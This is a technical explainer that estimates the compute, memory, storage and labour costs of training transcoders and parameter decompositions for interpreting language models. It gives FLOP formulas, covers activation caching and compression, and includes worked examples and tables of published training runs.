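# The computational cost of transcoders and parameter decomposition

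## The methods and the units in which their cost is measured

Transcoders and parameter decomposition are two families of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Both break a network's computation into many small parts, in the hope that a person or another AI model can work out what each part does. The network under study, called the target model, is already trained and stays fixed, but learning the parts requires a separate training run, sometimes on billions of words of text.

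It is hard to look up how much compute such a run takes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected published figures for a related method, the sparse autoencoder, in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field. Some were in tokens of text, some in hours on a particular graphics card, and one was given as over a fifth of the compute used to train the language model GPT-3. For parameter decomposition, they found reported figures only for models of up to about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Comparing the methods therefore requires converting between units and accounting for what each method produces.

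### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of $d$ numbers for each token from the first layer to the last. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified:

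$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attention}(x_{\text{pre}},\ \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, which is a grid of learned numbers that turns one vector into another. It then applies a nonlinear function to the results and multiplies by another weight matrix to get back to $d$ numbers. The intermediate results are the neurons. Weight matrices contain most of a large model's parameters. An activation is any vector that the model computes at one layer for one token.

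*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a small transformer with four layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers and 3,072 neurons per layer. Each layer has four attention matrices and two MLP matrices, making 24 in all. Based on the published dimensions, an estimated two thirds of the roughly 28 million parameters outside the vocabulary tables are in the MLP matrices, and the rest are in attention.

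### Why researchers replace neurons

Many of a model's neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor units to study even though finding them takes no extra computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition: a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second, much wider network whose units, called features, are each active on few tokens. Because this network has more units and uses few at a time, each feature is more likely to represent a single concept.

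Recent evidence weakens this case somewhat. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons on each token and trained one linear map to correct the output. The result matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, although it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Across 13 open transcoders, they also found that around half of all active features in late layers closely matched a single neuron. Transcoders kept a clear advantage on narrow concepts. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. It is therefore less obvious than it was in 2024 that late-layer features are worth the compute, and anyone budgeting for them can compare against a baseline that needs almost none.

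### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) is a wide, sparse network that imitates one MLP layer. It takes the same input $x$ and tries to produce the same output. Dunefsky and colleagues define it by two steps:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each of the $F$ features has a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the direction it reads from the input, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the direction it writes to the output. The entries of $z$ say how strongly each feature is active. Training minimises

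$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the squared error rewards accurate imitation and the penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Many later transcoders drop the penalty and use TopK, which simply keeps the $k$ largest entries. Leaving aside the small bias vectors, a PLT has $2dF$ parameters, and a full set for a model with $L$ layers has $2LdF$.

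The skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, write it as

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The linear path handles the part of the MLP layer that is close to a plain matrix multiplication, so the features can specialise in the rest. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, swapping in an ordinary transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active, raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23%. With the skip path, the rise was 0.73%, and the features were no harder to interpret. $W_{\text{skip}}$ has $d^2$ entries, so at $d = 2{,}048$ and 131,072 features it adds less than 1% to the transcoder's parameter count.

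A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) ties the layers together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, described the idea in a preliminary note, and Ameisen and colleagues developed it in full. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but writes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

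JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The training loss is the sum of the squared errors of all layers plus a sparsity penalty, so a lab has to train the whole CLT together, whereas it can train PLTs one at a time. A CLT can represent a concept that persists through ten layers as one feature instead of ten near-copies. However, it needs a separate decoder matrix for every pair of reading and writing layers, so its parameter count grows steeply with depth.

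Researchers mostly use transcoders to build a replacement model, which is the target model with its MLP layers swapped for the transcoder's reconstruction. From this they draw attribution graphs, which show how the active features influence each other and the output on one prompt. With the largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model picked the same next token as the target model on only about half of their test prompts. Transcoders also cover only MLP layers, and the graphs hold the attention patterns fixed, so they can show what information moved from one token to another but not why attention moved it.

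### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. It writes the target model's parameters $\theta$ as a sum,

$$\theta = \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots + \theta_C,$$

and looks for a sum in which most of the parts are unnecessary on any given input. That this should be possible at all is not obvious. One reason to expect it is that a part of a weight matrix may respond only to a certain direction in its input. When the current activation has nothing in that direction, the part multiplies zero and one can delete it without consequence.

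Bushnaq and colleagues count parts as unnecessary only if deleting any combination of them, wholly or partially, should leave the output unchanged. Two parts that cancel each other out therefore both count as necessary, because deleting only one does damage, even though deleting both changes nothing. The method has three versions so far: attribution-based (APD), stochastic (SPD) and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which is named for its search for harmful deletions during training. SPD and VPD build their sums from subcomponents, which are rank-one matrices, meaning that each reads one direction and writes one direction.

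Parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights into parts, so it applies to any weight matrix, including those in attention. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices of their small model. Transcoders for the same model would not cover the attention matrices, which hold a third of those parameters, and a fair cost comparison has to account for this difference.

### Counting active parts

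The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features or subcomponents active per token. It is easy to misread because some papers report it per layer and others for the whole model. Paulo and colleagues used between 32 and 128 active features per layer. In a 16-layer model, 32 per layer is 512 in total. Bushnaq and colleagues report an L0 of 205 for the whole model, out of 9,972 subcomponents that were ever meaningfully used. This is an average of between eight and nine active subcomponents per weight matrix.

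The units differ in size even under the same counting rule. A CLT feature has many output directions, while a PLT feature has one. An MLP layer has two weight matrices, so VPD needs subcomponents from both to reproduce what a single set of PLT features does. To account for these differences, Bushnaq and colleagues reported sparsity as active units per module, active units per reconstructed MLP output, and total active parameters.

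### Counting FLOPs

A decomposition uses five resources: arithmetic, accelerator memory, network bandwidth, storage, and the labour of interpreting the result. The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication.

As a rule of thumb, a forward pass over $D$ tokens of text takes about $2ND$ FLOPs in a network with $N$ parameters, and training on them takes about $6ND$. Both estimates go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). An appendix to *CWM* (2025), a report on an open coding model, explains the factors. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass requires about twice as much compute because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs. The estimates leave out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which take more compute as the text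 gets longer. This omitted compute is small as long as the model's width $d$ is well above a twelfth of the context length.

For decomposition, the $6ND$ estimate needs a slight adjustment because the target model is frozen. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) splits the $6ND$ into three parts: $2ND$ for the forward pass, $2ND$ for passing gradients back through the network, and $2ND$ for computing the weight gradients. A frozen model doesn't need the last part. If the transcoder only needs recorded activations, the target model requires $2ND$. If the training signal comes from the model's final output, gradients must also pass back through the frozen layers, which raises the target model's total to about $4ND$.

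Hu and colleagues apply the rules to PLTs with 8,192 features on each of the 28 layers of a model with 7.6 billion parameters, where $d$ is 3,584 and the training text has 380 million tokens:

- transcoder parameters: $2 \times 28 \times 3{,}584 \times 8{,}192 \approx 1.64$ billion
- running the target model to get activations: $2 \times 7.6\text{ billion} \times 380\text{ million} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs
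- training the transcoders: $6 \times 1.64\text{ billion} \times 380\text{ million} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs
- total: about $9.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs

This estimate assumes that the target model processes each token once, that inactive features require as much compute as active ones, and that the attention term is negligible. Running the target model accounts for more than half of the total. With four times as many features, the total is $2.1 \times 10^{19}$, and transcoder training accounts for most of it.

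### Memory, bandwidth, storage and labour

Accelerators are the chips, usually GPUs, that do the arithmetic, and each has a limited amount of fast memory. The common optimiser Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter it trains, so each parameter requires four stored numbers, including its value and gradient. The 1.64 billion parameters in the example therefore require about 6.6 billion numbers, or 13 gigabytes at two bytes each, excluding the activations and the target model. CLTs soon need more memory than a single chip has, so *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training them, divides the features among several GPUs.

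Dividing the work among chips creates network traffic, because each chip computes a partial reconstruction from its own features and the chips must add their results together at every training step. Ameisen and colleagues found that in their set-up a CLT needs the same FLOPs per chip as a PLT but multiplies the network traffic by the number of layers.

A lab that saves activations to disk for reuse also needs storage. For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on Llama 3.2 1B, Draye and colleagues put the activation cache for 300 million tokens at roughly 20 terabytes, or about 4 terabytes after compression.

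Labour is what FLOP counts most often leave out. A trained transcoder's features are unlabelled, so someone has to work out what they mean. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features by hand and saw a clear pattern in 41. Doing this for millions of features is impractical, so most groups now use a language model. Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 text examples for each feature, had it write an explanation, and had the same model test whether the explanation predicted where the feature fires. People still read the attribution graphs, and even after pruning, one graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

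### Why GPU-hours and FLOPs diverge

Labs pay for hours on a chip, which are only loosely related to FLOPs. Hu and colleagues trained adapters, transcoders that capture only the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Their full recipe for the 7.6-billion-parameter model also trains on the final output, which brings their estimate to $4.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. The run took four and a half days on two A100 GPUs, or 216 GPU-hours. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens, would take about eight times as many FLOPs ($3.8 \times 10^{20}$), which they convert to a similar number of hours, about 210, on the newer H100.

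Chip speed accounts for part of the gap. The H100 is about three times as fast as the A100, based on the manufacturer's rated peaks for 16-bit arithmetic (989 trillion and 312 trillion FLOPs per second). The rest is utilisation, the share of peak speed that a job reaches. Ameisen and colleagues assume 50%, while Hu and colleagues' run works out at about 20% on the same rated peaks. The comparison probably makes the CLT look better than it should, because the 50% is a planning figure and the 20% comes from a real run. Low utilisation is common because chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory, from disk or from each other.

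Cutting FLOPs does not always save time. Draye and colleagues wrote a routine that computes a CLT's output from its active features alone. At their largest setting, where the dictionary is 32 times as wide as the residual stream (65,536 features), the routine was faster than ordinary dense multiplication only below about 100 active features. At that point it took just as long despite doing well under 1% of the arithmetic, because fetching scattered rows from memory is slow and GPUs are very good at dense multiplication. FLOPs are still the better unit for comparing methods across laboratories, but GPU-hours are better for estimating the bill.

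### Four questions for a budget

Before any of these sums can start, a budget needs four answers.

The number of layers a decomposition must cover depends on the question. Studying a single MLP layer requires one transcoder, while building an attribution graph requires transcoders for every MLP layer. Recording activations from every layer takes no more FLOPs than recording them from one, since the target model runs from start to finish anyway, but it multiplies the data to move and store.

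The FLOPs needed to train a transcoder rise in proportion to its number of features. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with 300,000 to 30 million features, counted over all layers, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The number of training tokens varies widely in published work. Draye and colleagues used 300 million, Paulo and colleagues used 8 billion, and the largest Haiku run used about 16 billion. Training on more tokens is not always useful. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), which drew on a 10-billion-token dataset, the training loss had generally levelled off after about 4,000 steps.

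It is best to settle first what the result is for, because the answer constrains the other three questions. The chain-of-thought project aimed to check a model's reasoning from its internal computation, so it trained a transcoder for every MLP layer it targeted in Llama 3.1 8B. Hu and colleagues wanted to know only what fine-tuning had changed, which proved much easier to model. For them, 8,192 features per layer were enough, whereas crosscoders (a related method) on similar models had used 32,000.

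## Collecting and storing the activations

To train transcoders, a lab first runs the frozen target model over a large body of text and records each MLP layer's input and output vectors for every token. It then shuffles these pairs and feeds them to the trainer in batches of several thousand tokens. If the training loss only compares predicted MLP outputs with recorded ones, the trainer doesn't need to run the target model again.

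The arithmetic is one forward pass per token. The harder problem is usually the volume of data.

### How much space activations need

The storage for a full set of MLP inputs and outputs is

$$\text{bytes} = \text{tokens} \times L \times 2 \times d \times b$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, the 2 covers input and output, $d$ is the width of the residual stream, and $b$ is the number of bytes per stored number. At 16-bit precision, $b$ is 2. For Llama 3.2 1B, with 16 layers and a width of 2,048, this comes to 131,072 bytes per token, whereas the token itself takes only two to four bytes as text.

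The table applies the formula to four models: Llama 3.2 1B; the 7.6-billion-parameter model from the earlier FLOP example; Google's Gemma 2 9B; and Kimi K2 Thinking, an open trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. The totals are estimates that assume 16-bit numbers and no compression.

| Target model | Tokens | Layers | Width | Per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 300 million | 16 | 2,048 | 0.13 MB | 39 TB |
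| 7.6B model | 380 million | 28 | 3,584 | 0.40 MB | 153 TB |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 billion | 42 | 3,584 | 0.60 MB | 4.8 PB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3 billion | 61 | 7,168 | 1.75 MB | 5.2 PB |

Storage grows much more slowly than model size. Kimi K2 has about 800 times as many parameters as Llama 3.2 1B but needs only 13 times as much space per token, because a model's parameter count grows with the square of its width, while the size of its activations grows only in proportion to width. The number of training tokens matters just as much, which is why Gemma 2 9B needs nearly as much storage as a model a hundred times its size.

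Storage also depends on numerical precision. Google DeepMind stored activations as 32-bit numbers for *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large open collection of sparse autoencoders. At that precision, the activations for 8 billion tokens from a single location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 terabytes. Google DeepMind (2025) put the total for the successor project at roughly 110 petabytes.

### A harvest from a trillion-parameter model

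The most detailed public account of collecting activations from a very large model is *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire recorded activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking over 3 billion tokens. Each node (a server with eight GPUs) processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten nodes finished in six hours. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes.

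That is an estimated 480 GPU-hours. By Goodfire's account, a more naive approach would have taken closer to a week on the same machines, or about 13,000 GPU-hours. Most of the speedup came from building on SGLang, an open-source server for running language models that is heavily optimised to keep GPUs busy. The run also processed only existing text, so it could handle many token positions at once. Generating new text is much slower because each token depends on the ones before it. To collect activations from the model's own answers, a lab has to generate those answers first, which takes more compute.

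SGLang's optimisations made the recording harder, though, because they merge unrelated texts into one batch and cut long texts into chunks. Goodfire had to track which token each activation came from. Saving to disk could also have stalled the model, so the engineers copied each activation to a reserved area of GPU memory, which is fast, and let separate processes move it to ordinary memory and then to disk while the model kept running.

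Goodfire used the data to train a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the vector it reads, so it needed one residual-stream vector per token. A transcoder for one layer needs two vectors per token, and a full set needs two at every layer. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's documentation, lists a width of 7,168 and 61 layers, so a full set needs 122 times as much data as Goodfire collected. This is the 5.2 petabytes in the table, or about 4 petabytes if the data compress as well as Goodfire's did (from an estimated 43 terabytes to 33).

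If each node recorded all 61 layers at 14,000 tokens per second, it would produce around 24 gigabytes of activations per second, compared with 0.2 in Goodfire's run. The amount of computation would stay the same, but the run would still take 480 GPU-hours only if the network and disks could handle that rate.

### Storing activations or recomputing them

A lab can avoid storing the activations by running the target model during training and discarding them after use. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, did this because its researchers lacked the disk space and speed for a cache. The language model filled a buffer in memory, the trainer drew activations from it in random order, and the model refilled it whenever it was half empty.

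*Gemma Scope* stored its activations on disk. It calculates that keeping them there for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. Another reason was to be able to retrain with different sparsity settings. It expects recomputing to be the better choice where disk space is limited or disks are slow, or where a lab knows all its training settings in advance.

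Draye and colleagues support both modes in their library and measured when caching pays off. Reading from a cache was the fastest way to supply activations, but someone has to write the cache first. A simplified version of their break-even calculation takes $t_f$ as the time to compute one token's activations, $t_w$ as the time to write them, $t_r$ as the time to read them back, and $m$ as the number of machines filling the cache in parallel. Caching saves time once the number of uses per activation exceeds

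$$r = \frac{t_f + t_w}{m\,(t_f - t_r)}$$

Suppose writing takes as long as computing, and reading takes a fifth as long. Caching is then faster from the third use with one machine, and from the first use with four. This comparison is of elapsed time, however, and four machines for an hour cost as much as one machine for four hours, so a lab that pays by the GPU-hour would use $m = 1$.

Per-layer transcoders train separately, so a lab could record one layer's activations, train on them, delete them and move on to the next layer. For Kimi K2, this would reduce peak storage to an estimated 86 terabytes, but it would take 61 harvests, or about 29,000 GPU-hours at Goodfire's speed. This wouldn't work for a cross-layer transcoder, which needs every layer's activations for the same token at the same time.

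### Reusing a smaller cache

Activations can also be reused within a single training run. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They held the total number of training tokens fixed and varied how many were distinct. Reconstruction improved quickly as the number of distinct activations grew, then levelled off. With 1.28 billion training tokens in total, an autoencoder with 16,000 features did nearly as well on 20 million activations repeated 64 times as on activations that were never repeated. One with 128,000 features needed 160 million activations, repeated 8 times, to come as close.

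Using each activation eight times in the 7.6-billion-parameter example would reduce the total compute from $9.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs to an estimated $4.5 \times 10^{18}$, and the cache from 153 terabytes to 19. This assumes that repetition harms transcoders no more than it harms sparse autoencoders, which Koriagin and colleagues did not test.

I expect rare features to be affected first. Koriagin and colleagues point out that, if tokens were independent, a feature that occurs with probability $p$ would be missing from a cache of $U$ activations with probability $(1-p)^U$. A feature that fires once in 20 million tokens would then have a 37% chance of being absent from the 20-million cache, and training on the cache repeatedly couldn't recover it. Losing it would barely change the average reconstruction error. Their results hint at this effect, since automated interpretability scores needed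 two to four times as many distinct activations as reconstruction did to get close to their best, although the differences were small.

### Compressing the cache

Draye and colleagues compress activations by rounding each number to an 8-bit integer (int8), which has 256 possible values, and storing a scale factor for each layer. They then apply zstd, a general-purpose lossless compressor. Together these steps reduce storage by up to a factor of 3.6, and the rounding introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

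Their Llama 3.2 1B cache shrank from about 20 terabytes to about 4, a factor of five rather than 3.6. The storage formula also gives an uncompressed size of 39 terabytes at 16 bits, not 20. Dividing 39 by 3.6 gives about 11 terabytes, which is a safer figure to plan with.

How much the 12.5% error matters depends on what it measures. The cross-layer transcoder that Draye and colleagues trained on this model explained about 75% of the variance in the MLP outputs and missed the other 25%. If 12.5% is the typical size of the error relative to the activation, the error is only 1.6% of the squared magnitude, which is small next to that 25%. If 12.5% is already a share of variance, the error is half as large as the transcoder's own, and a lab should worry. Rounding also hurts small values most, because a few very large activations in a layer stretch the scale and leave the small ones with few distinct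 levels. Training the same transcoder on compressed and uncompressed activations from a small model would show how much the compression matters, and would take fairly little compute.

### Shuffling

Neighbouring tokens usually come from the same document and deal with the same subject. Without shuffling, a batch would contain many near-repeats, and training would adjust the transcoder's features to one document after another. Ameisen and colleagues shuffled individual tokens and found that transcoders did significantly worse without shuffling.

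Shuffling is easy when the data fit in memory. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes the team's first method for larger datasets, which split the job among many machines. Each machine read the entire dataset and wrote out its share of the shuffled result. By the time the dataset reached 100 terabytes, this took days.

The replacement shuffles the data in several passes. Each machine reads a different part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into 100 files. The first files from all the machines together make up a random hundredth of the dataset, which another pass can shuffle separately. With 100 gigabytes of memory per machine, two passes can shuffle 10 terabytes, three can shuffle a petabyte and four can shuffle 100 petabytes. The full Kimi K2 set would need four passes. Each pass reads and writes the whole dataset, so the shuffle would move an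 estimated 42 petabytes in total.

A full shuffle may be unnecessary. *Gemma Scope* shuffled activations in buckets of about a million and guessed, without checking, that a perfect shuffle would not help much. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept the same method. A bucket for one location in Gemma 2 9B takes up about 14 gigabytes at 32 bits and fits in memory. A bucket covering every layer of Kimi K2 would take up 1.75 terabytes, so even shuffling in buckets becomes awkward for a cross-layer transcoder, whose training data have to keep all the layers of a token together.

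### Supplying data fast enough

Transcoders are shallow networks that process data quickly, so slow disk reads can leave GPUs idle, most likely when the transcoder is small. Training a PLT with $F$ features takes about $12dF$ FLOPs per token and reads $4d$ bytes per token at 16 bits, or $3F$ FLOPs per byte. An H100 running at half its rated peak would therefore need to read an estimated 20 gigabytes per second to train a PLT with 8,192 features, but only 1.3 gigabytes per second with 131,072.

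The *Gemma Scope* team needed to read activations at more than a gigabyte per second to train each autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B. Their servers read the data once and passed it to several training jobs for the same layer. Draye and colleagues offer LZ4 compression, which saves less space than zstd but is faster to write and read.

### Why parameter decomposition has to run the model

Stored activations are not enough for parameter decomposition, because its loss depends on what the target model outputs when parts of it are weakened or deleted. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which introduced SPD, every training step draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and builds a masked version of each weight matrix:

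$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,\vec{U}_c \vec{V}_c^{\top}, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

Here $\vec{U}_c \vec{V}_c^{\top}$ is the subcomponent, and $g_c$ is the causal importance function's estimate of how important it is for the current input. Masking leaves a subcomponent intact if $g_c = 1$ and can shrink it by any amount if $g_c = 0$. The training loss compares the masked model's final output with the original model's.

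The masks and subcomponents change at every step. Once they alter one layer, later layers receive activations that the original model never produced, so a cache of the original model's activations would not contain them. SPD also has a loss that masks only one layer at a time. A cache could supply that layer's input, but the rest of the model would still have to run to produce an output. The harmful deletions that Bushnaq and colleagues search for in VPD also depend on the current state of the decomposition.

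A cache could replace the unmasked forward pass, which provides the original output and the activations that the causal importance function takes as input. Training would still have to compute the masked passes and the gradients that flow back through them. Caching is similarly limited for transcoders that train on the target model's final output, including a few that McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned in this way. These runs need only text on disk, but they have to keep the target model in accelerator memory and run it at every step.

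## Estimating the training cost of per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

Once a lab has the activations, the amount of arithmetic needed to train a transcoder depends on the transcoder's parameter count and the number of training tokens. The lab can work out both before the run starts, but the number of hours training will take is much harder to predict.

### Counting parameters

With $L$ MLP layers, $F$ features per layer and a residual stream of width $d$, each encoder or decoder matrix has $Fd$ numbers.

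A set of PLTs has one encoder and one decoder per layer:

$$N_{\text{PLT}} = 2LFd$$

A CLT also has one encoder per layer, but it needs many more decoders. Features in the first layer write to all $L$ layers, features in the second write to $L-1$, and so on down to the last layer, whose features write only to their own. That makes $L(L+1)/2$ decoders:

$$N_{\text{CLT}} = LFd + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}Fd = \frac{L(L+3)}{2}Fd$$

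A CLT has $(L+3)/4$ times as many parameters as a set of PLTs, which is 4.75 times as many at 16 layers and about 16 times at 60. This ratio holds only if both have the same number of features, but Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs need fewer features to perform equally well.

Published figures don't always match these formulas exactly, partly because $L$ counts only layers with an MLP. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 layers. The treatment of a feature's own layer also causes discrepancies. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) let features write to their own layer as well as later ones, as the formula above assumes. But the parameter formula that Draye and colleagues give in an appendix leaves out one set of $L$ matrices. Their example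 of 27.4 billion parameters for Llama 3.2 1B also assumes 98,304 features per layer, whereas the CLT they trained has 65,536.

At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, training on $D$ tokens takes

$$C_{\text{PLT}} \approx 12LFdD, \qquad C_{\text{CLT}} \approx 3L(L+3)FdD$$

This estimate is slightly high because it includes gradients for the encoders' inputs, which the trainer doesn't need since the recorded activations are fixed. Leaving them out reduces the arithmetic by a sixth for a PLT, but by only 3 or 4% for a 16-layer CLT, where encoders are a small part of the total.

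Ameisen and colleagues published two planning estimates that make a good check:

| Target model | Layers | Width | Features in total | Tokens | Their estimate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | $4.0 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 3,584 | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | $7.3 \times 10^{21}$ |

The formula's estimates are about 5% too high in both cases, which is close enough for a budget. The second run would take 18 times as much compute as the first, though its model is only about four times as large, because it would also use 2.5 times as many features and 3 times as many tokens. The model's greater width and depth each multiply the compute by about 1.6. The CLT for Gemma 2 9B would have an estimated 400 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many as the model itself.

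### A worked example: Llama 3.2 1B

Draye and colleagues published nearly everything needed to cost their CLT for Llama 3.2 1B. It covers 16 layers with 65,536 features each, the residual stream is 2,048 wide, and they trained on 307 million tokens. The estimate runs as follows:

- one encoder or decoder matrix: $65{,}536 \times 2{,}048 \approx 134$ million parameters
- encoders: $16 \times 134\text{ million} \approx 2.1$ billion
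- decoders: $136 \times 134\text{ million} \approx 18.3$ billion
- whole CLT: about 20.4 billion
- training: $6 \times 20.4\text{ billion} \times 307\text{ million} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs

The target model has 1.24 billion parameters, so the CLT is about 16 times its size. Running the target model once over the same text takes about $7.6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, which adds only 2% to the CLT's training compute. A set of PLTs with the same number of features would have 4.3 billion parameters and take $7.9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs to train. These estimates assume dense arithmetic, meaning the GPUs also do the multiplications for inactive features.

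Draye and colleagues report that training took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s, or 141 GPU-hours. Dividing the FLOPs by the time gives 74 trillion FLOPs per second on each GPU, about 7.5% of the H100's rated peak of 989 trillion. At the 50% utilization that Ameisen and colleagues assume, the run would have taken under three hours.

### Why the run was so far below peak speed

At 8,192 tokens per step, the run took about 37,500 steps of 1.7 seconds each. At the hardware's peak speed, the arithmetic in each step would take 0.13 seconds. Draye and colleagues don't break down the other 1.6 seconds, but rough estimates make some explanations more likely than others.

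Traffic between the GPUs probably adds little to the training time here. At every step, the GPUs add together partial reconstructions that total about half a gigabyte at 16 bits, which the links inside an H100 server can move in a few milliseconds. A CLT that spans many servers would have to send more data over slower links.

Slow data loading is a more plausible cause. When the GPUs split the features, each one still needs the full batch of tokens, which is about 1.1 gigabytes once decompressed. Even at the speed the run reached, the server had to deliver an estimated 0.6 gigabytes per second to each of eight GPUs. If the server's disks or processors couldn't go faster, the GPUs would have spent most of each step waiting for data.

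The group's other published run fits this explanation. Their CLT for GPT-2 has an estimated 1.7 billion parameters, a twelfth as many as the one for Llama, but the run processed only 2.4 times as many tokens per second. If arithmetic had been the limit, the speed difference should have been much larger. In activations per second, the two runs' speeds are within a factor of about 1.5 of each other. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the GPT-2 run used 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower.

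The GPUs may also have done less arithmetic than the dense estimate assumes, because the library can skip the decoders of inactive features once few enough features are active. The Llama run reached that point about a third of the way through. If the library skipped those decoders, the real utilisation was below 7.5%.

For a first budget with open-source code, 5 to 10% of peak is therefore a safer assumption than 50%. At 7.5%, the 210 H100-hours that Ameisen and colleagues estimate for Gemma 2 2B would become 1,400. Timing a few hundred steps on the actual machines and scaling up to the full run would give a better estimate.

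### Published runs

Few groups publish enough to repeat this calculation. BluelightAI's *Introducing Cross-Layer Transcoders for Qwen3* announces CLTs for two small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family and gives the CLTs' width and token count. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a study of whether language models choose words in advance, uses open PLTs for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

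The table lists these alongside runs from sources already introduced. The FLOPs are estimates from the formulas above, except for Hu and colleagues' figure, which is their own and includes training on the model's final output. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Source | Design and target model | Features per layer | Tokens | Hardware and time | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draye and colleagues | CLT, GPT-2 | 24,576 | 209 million | 8 H100s, 5h04m | $2.1 \times 10^{18}$ |
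| Draye and colleagues | CLT, Llama 3.2 1B | 65,536 | 307 million | 8 H100s, 17h35m | $3.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| BluelightAI | CLT, Qwen3-1.7B | 20,480 | 750 million | – | $8.2 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Ameisen and colleagues | CLT, 18-layer model | about 590,000 | 3 billion | – | – |
| Ameisen and colleagues | CLT, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million in total | 16 billion | – | – |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | PLT, one layer of Gemma 3 4B | 32,000 to 1 million | – | 1 H200, about 3 hours | – |
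| Shabalin and Piotrowski | five PLT sets, Gemma 3 4B | – | – | about 140 H200-hours | – |
| Hu and colleagues | PLT adapters, 7.6B model | 8,192 | 380 million | 2 A100s, 4.5 days | $4.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* | PLT set, Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 10 billion, up to 4 times | 32 H200s | up to $8.2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | PLT set, Qwen3-14B | 163,840 | – | – | – |

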